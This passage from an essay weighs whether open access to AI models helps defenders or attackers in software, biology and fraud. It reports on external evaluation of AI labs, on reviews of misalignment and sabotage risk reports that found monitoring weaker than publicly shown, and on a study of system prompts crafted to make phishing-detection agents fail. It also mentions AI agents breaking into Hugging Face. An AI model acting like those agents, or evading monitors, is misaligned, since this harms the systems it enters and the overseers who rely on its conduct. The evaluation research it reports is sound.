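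Many companies offer only an email address for reporting flaws, and developers that pay bounties often limit them to security flaws. Longpre and Appel would extend bounties to safety problems, such as a model that gives bad mental health advice.

The largest external benefit probably comes from finding flaws that "transfer", meaning they also exist in similar models. If six developers' models share a weakness and a researcher tells only one developer, the users of the other five remain exposed. Longpre and Appel propose a coordination center that would send each report to every affected company and later publish it. The delay matters because an attacker who reads about a weakness in one model can try to exploit it in the others.

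Open weights help both safety researchers and attackers. Researchers can use a downloaded model to compute attacks and then test whether they work on closed models, which helps them audit systems they can't see inside. Attackers can use the same method. The developer of a closed model can respond simply, though, because a change to a public service reaches every user at once. Fixes to AI services therefore avoid the installation delay that makes software patches so risky.

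The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Whether people switch depends on who suffers from the flaw. A firm whose model writes insecure code has good reason to update, but a criminal whose model answers forbidden questions doesn't. Reporting flaws in open models should therefore protect users from their own tools much better than it protects the public from misuse.

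### What outsiders cannot see in a released model

Broad access also comes too late for some dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for developers, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problem arose well before the finished model existed, so tests of the final model could not have caught it. A company's own use of an unreleased model can be dangerous, depending partly on how well the company monitors it, and outside researchers can't learn about that use or the monitoring by downloading the model.

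Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have about the same access as employees, and two leading companies have moved toward this. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

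METR's earlier work shows how much difference privileged access can make. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The public got a redacted version of the report, while Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

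The three METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

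This review was still fairly light. The reviewers saw Anthropic's internal report but not the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

Deeper access brought more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might have preferred a different interpretation from METR's, but they can't check without seeing the evidence.

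The same work led METR to disagree with Anthropic on one important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can learn that METR disagrees, but they can't see all of its reasons. This is better than hearing only from Anthropic, but they learn much less than an outsider could by testing a downloaded model.

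Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators saw five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

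Public use of a model can help even reviewers with privileged access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and that the survey was weak evidence anyway. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported since the model's release that it could automate research in any important field. This lack of reports is weak evidence, since a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it, but it is evidence that reviewers can get only when many people can use the model.

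### Can chosen evaluators replace everyone else?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of them. In its published reviews, METR has repeatedly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is evidence against the strongest form of this criticism. The reviews don't answer the point about authority, since Anthropic could end the arrangement.

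The small number of auditors is another limit. Longpre and Appel think thousands of independent researchers could help find flaws, compared with six METR employees at Anthropic. A small team has to choose a few questions and will miss problems that someone with unusual knowledge would notice at once. For example, a nurse might see that a model gives wrong doses for newborns. The nurse would need only a public service and a working report form, not the model's weights.

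Chosen evaluators and outsiders therefore mostly find different things. Chosen evaluators can study unreleased models and a company's monitoring, while outsiders can test released models in far more ways and let others repeat the results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Tests are hard for others to repeat when the evidence is redacted.

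A developer could give researchers who study a model's internals much of the benefit of open weights without publishing them, by offering what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Researchers could study neurons and fine-tune the model on the developer's machines but couldn't take a copy. This would let them check whether Cammarata's results hold for a leading closed model, and criminals would gain much less than they would if they could download the weights. But the developer could still turn away an unknown student, watch what researchers were doing, or retire the model halfway through a study.

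Open weights avoid those restrictions, but researchers don't always need the newest ones. Cammarata's main estimate came from Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3. Qwen3-32B would still be available if the next model stayed closed. Publishing a more powerful model therefore helps researchers only with questions that existing open models can't answer, such as whether a stronger model is better at recognizing when someone is testing it. Those questions may be among the most important in AI safety, but they make up a small part of the research done with open weights.

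## Does the argument hold for biology and fraud?

Broad access can help software defenders because they can remove a flaw completely, copy the patch to every user at almost no cost, and safely attack their own systems to find flaws. Real projects often fall short of this, as curl's backlog and Alpine's half-patched server showed, but defenders in biology and fraud prevention mostly lack these advantages to begin with.

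In biology, the main vulnerability is that people can catch diseases, and a download can't fix that. A vaccine is the closest equivalent to a software patch, but every dose costs money and somebody has to deliver it. People also can't safely test their own defenses by infecting themselves.

### From a design to a protected person

If an AI model designs a promising vaccine in an afternoon, researchers still have to make it and test it in a laboratory. They then have to run trials in volunteers, because healthy people will only take a vaccine that is very safe. A manufacturer has to produce millions of doses, and enough people have to agree to take them. If design normally takes two months of a two-year program, making it instantaneous shortens the program by only about 8 percent. AI may speed up some of the other steps too, but researchers will still have to wait months to see whether volunteers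 fall ill.

An attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and skill, so access to a model doesn't immediately lead to harm. But unlike a defender, an attacker doesn't need safety trials, a regulator's approval or the public's trust. If a model saves both sides the same amount of thinking, the defender usually has more left to do. The defender could therefore benefit long after the attacker does, whereas a software company can sometimes find and fix a flaw within days.

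### How much does a model help a novice?

The attacker's side of this comparison depends on whether a model can replace training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. The tasks ranged from measuring tiny amounts of liquid to growing cells, and together modeled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

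Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the completion rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no benefit. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, and the AI group's opinion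 of the models fell during the trial.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* gives a reason to doubt that hands-on skill was the real obstacle, as many readers of the trial concluded. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work at RAND and SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people with getting this step right, and only 12 of them (21 percent) went on to succeed in the laboratory. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent.

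The models had often given wrong advice at the planning step, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes. The 41 percent figure is probably somewhat too high for the average novice, because people who planned well may also have been better at the hands-on work. Still, the reanalysis shows that the 2025 trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

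Jia, Bostock, Mak and their coauthors argue more generally in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard. They have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience and think the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. Repeating the trial with current models would test this much better than further argument.

Models already help novices a great deal with biology work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.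 But only ten people did the written tests, and participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that gains are larger in digital analysis than in physical work. It cites a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which the best model scored 43.8 percent and virologists scored 22.1 percent in their own specialties.

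The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

### Vaccines, treatments and detectors

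AI has also begun to contribute to medicine. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medicine breakthrough* (2026), scientists say they have for the first time used AI-designed viruses to treat a person with a life-threatening bacterial infection. This shows that at least one AI design has reached a patient, but a single case can't show how well the treatment works, because we can't know what would have happened without it.

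*Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes work at an earlier stage. Researchers have designed proteins that attach to the influenza virus or to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, and these might become treatments. Other designed proteins could capture a dangerous agent from a sample so that a detector can find it. Most of these projects have not yet gone through the slow part of development.

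### A part of biology that can be patched

Some biological defenses are software. Many companies that make DNA to order, for example, use it to check each order for dangerous sequences. The practice goes back to voluntary US guidance from 2010. Edward You, who worked on the guidance for the FBI, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that there were two questions, what people were ordering and why. The guidance dealt much better with the first question.

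Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested the screening software with freely available AI tools for designing proteins and found that it could not reliably recognize dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. They then wrote patches and got them into use. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the patched software caught 97 percent of the redesigned versions.

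This is the best biological example of a positive security externality from open AI tools. The defenders could test their own system on a computer without making anything dangerous, and they could fix the flaw. The update was easy to copy, and it protects people who have never heard of DNA screening.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of four patched tools on about 5,500 sequences, most of them altered by AI. Two tools did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on their first results. But the tools compare orders with known threats, so the researchers expect them to become less effective as AI gets better at designing proteins unlike any known ones. They want tools that predict what a sequence does, but none is ready for everyday use.

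The researchers keep their detailed data private, and other scientists have to apply for access. Publishing the data could help attackers for a long time, because any supplier that doesn't update stays open to misuse by anyone.

That makes the number of suppliers that screen as important as how well they screen. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Suppose 80 percent do, and each catches 97 percent of dangerous orders. A criminal who picks a supplier at random gets caught 78 percent of the time, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid being caught by ordering from them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that leave criminals unsure which suppliers these are, much as Lojack deterred thieves because they couldn't tell which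 cars had it.

In early November 2026, the White House published a national screening policy. It applies only to federally funded science, and Congress would have to extend it to the rest, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization. So 16 years after the voluntary guidance, the government has still not made screening a general requirement, though patching the screening software took far less time.

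Monrad and colleagues work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that campaigns for screening, but they say that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without more patches. They also say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough. Other defenses could then matter more. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points to safeguards in AI models and to outbreak surveillance, which can help even when nobody knows where a disease came from.

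Google DeepMind is also trying out a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins that would help DNA suppliers judge orders. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* calls it a proof of concept. The mark's usefulness would depend on how many design tools add it, and someone running an open-weight tool could probably turn it off.

### Do medical researchers need everyone to have access?

You argues that AI's role in solving biosecurity problems deserves at least as much attention as its threats. Supporters of broad scientific access can add that nobody knows in advance who will design the next treatment, and that a selection committee could overlook a university laboratory working on a regional disease as easily as the programmer who serves sixty clinics. Wittmann and colleagues could probably have got special access to protein-design tools, but a graduate student with the same idea might not have.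 Broad access also helps with the ordinary research and training that every countermeasure depends on.

Developers can instead give specialists separate access to the riskiest abilities, which works better in biology than in software. The volunteer who checked the image library needed only a laptop, so restricting the model would have excluded a useful defender. Turning a vaccine design into a vaccine requires a laboratory, and most suitable laboratories belong to institutions that a developer can verify. Waiting for approval also does less damage in biology, because two weeks are only about 2 percent of a two-year vaccine program.

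Developers can't offer separate access for open-weight models, and outsiders may be able to rebuild specialized tools that developers withhold. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of this that the institute built with SecureBio. If agents can recreate such tools from limited public information, withholding them will delay outsiders less.

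The reply seems stronger for the small set of abilities that would help someone cause an epidemic. Defenders who need those abilities are relatively few and easy to identify, their gains come slowly, and a single mistake could kill more people than any software flaw. The reply is much weaker for biology in general, where restrictions would burden millions of students, doctors and researchers to stop very few attackers.

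### Scams that are cheaper to write

Fraud exploits human trust, which Shevlane and Dafoe considered hard to patch. A bank can warn a million customers for almost nothing, but many won't read the warning and others will forget it by the time a scammer calls. Companies can at least test their staff with fake phishing emails. In controlled simulations, roughly 9 to 20 percent of people fall for them, according to *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026). Training may lower that rate, but companies have to repeat it for each new employee.

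*SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, reports that models can produce personalized messages 96 percent faster than people can. If a message takes 25 minutes by hand, a model needs one minute, so a scammer can write 25 times as many in the same time. Filters would then have to stop 96 percent of the messages to keep the number of victims the same. The real increase should be smaller, because scammers also spend time talking to victims and moving the money.

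AI-written phishing emails are also convincing. In a user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people gave AI-written emails based on public social media data an average realism rating of 4.17, while a comparison group gave other phishing emails 3.77. Among the 35 AI-written emails, those that seemed more personal tended to seem less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49).

These ratings don't measure how many people would have lost money. Someone asked to judge a phishing email reads it more carefully than someone clearing an inbox. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which tested how much workplace detail makes a message believable, says that its participants knew the messages were simulated and that it doesn't estimate real-world success. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted scams are well documented but that systematic data on their number and severity are limited. So there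 is decent evidence that AI makes scams cheaper and believable, but no decent evidence of how much it has added to losses.

### Who can spot them?

Anyone with access to a chatbot can paste in a strange email and ask whether it is a scam. This probably helps people who are already suspicious, but it does not help those who aren't, and a well-personalized message is less likely to raise suspicion.

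An AI agent that checks every email would avoid this problem, but its performance depends heavily on its instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* found that agents could miss more than 97 percent of phishing emails when given instructions that looked valid but that the researchers had designed to make them fail. Ordinary instructions should do much better, but a person who sets up an agent at home can't easily tell how well it works. Email providers can test their settings on millions of messages, which is another reason to rely on central defense.

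When a provider finds a scammer's address, it can block that address for everyone within minutes. Unlike a patch, the block removes only one route to the victim. The scammer can set up a new address cheaply, and the victim is as trusting as before. Changes to how payments work may last longer. For example, a bank can hold the first large transfer to a new account until it has phoned the customer on a number already on file. This can stop a false request however well AI has written it, but it annoys customers and fails if the scammer has also fooled the customer.

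The best-known case of AI detecting fraud at a bank comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and prevent a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

This case shows only that such a model can help at least once. Anthropic describes it in one sentence and doesn't explain what the model noticed or whether the bank's usual checks would have caught the fraud anyway. It also doesn't say how many frauds were missed or how many legitimate transfers were delayed. If the bank faced 200 attempts like this a year, a system that caught only 1 percent of them would still produce two such stories. Anthropic also had an interest in choosing a success to report. Because the bank was in a restricted program, the case supports giving strong models to selected defenders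 at least as much as it supports giving them to everyone.

But AI checks on large transfers make economic sense. If a bank spends $30 on each alarm, the $1.5 million it saved would pay for 50,000 of them. Stopping a fraudulent $60 purchase would pay for only two. Banks can therefore afford many false alarms on large business payments, while people who lose smaller sums will depend more on cheap automatic filters.

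Restricting new models would probably prevent little email fraud, because older models already write good scams and a request for a scam email can look like a request for an ordinary business letter. By the same reasoning, releasing another model adds little to this harm. This reasoning may not apply to agents that can carry on thousands of phone conversations at once, and surveys of how people rate emails don't measure the effect of such agents.

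### The three fields side by side

| | Software | Biology | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removable weakness** | Usually yes, with a patch | Mostly no; vaccines reduce susceptibility, and screening software can be patched | Mostly no; people stay trusting, but banks can change payment rules |
| **Cost of spreading protection** | Almost nothing per copy, plus the work of installing it | High for vaccines and treatments, low for screening updates | Low for filters, higher for training and payment checks |
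| **Delay** | Days to months | Often years for vaccines and treatments, less for screening updates | Minutes to block an address, much longer to change habits |
| **Who must act** | Maintainers and the software's users | Laboratories, regulators, manufacturers, health services, the public and DNA suppliers | Banks, email and phone companies, employers and customers |
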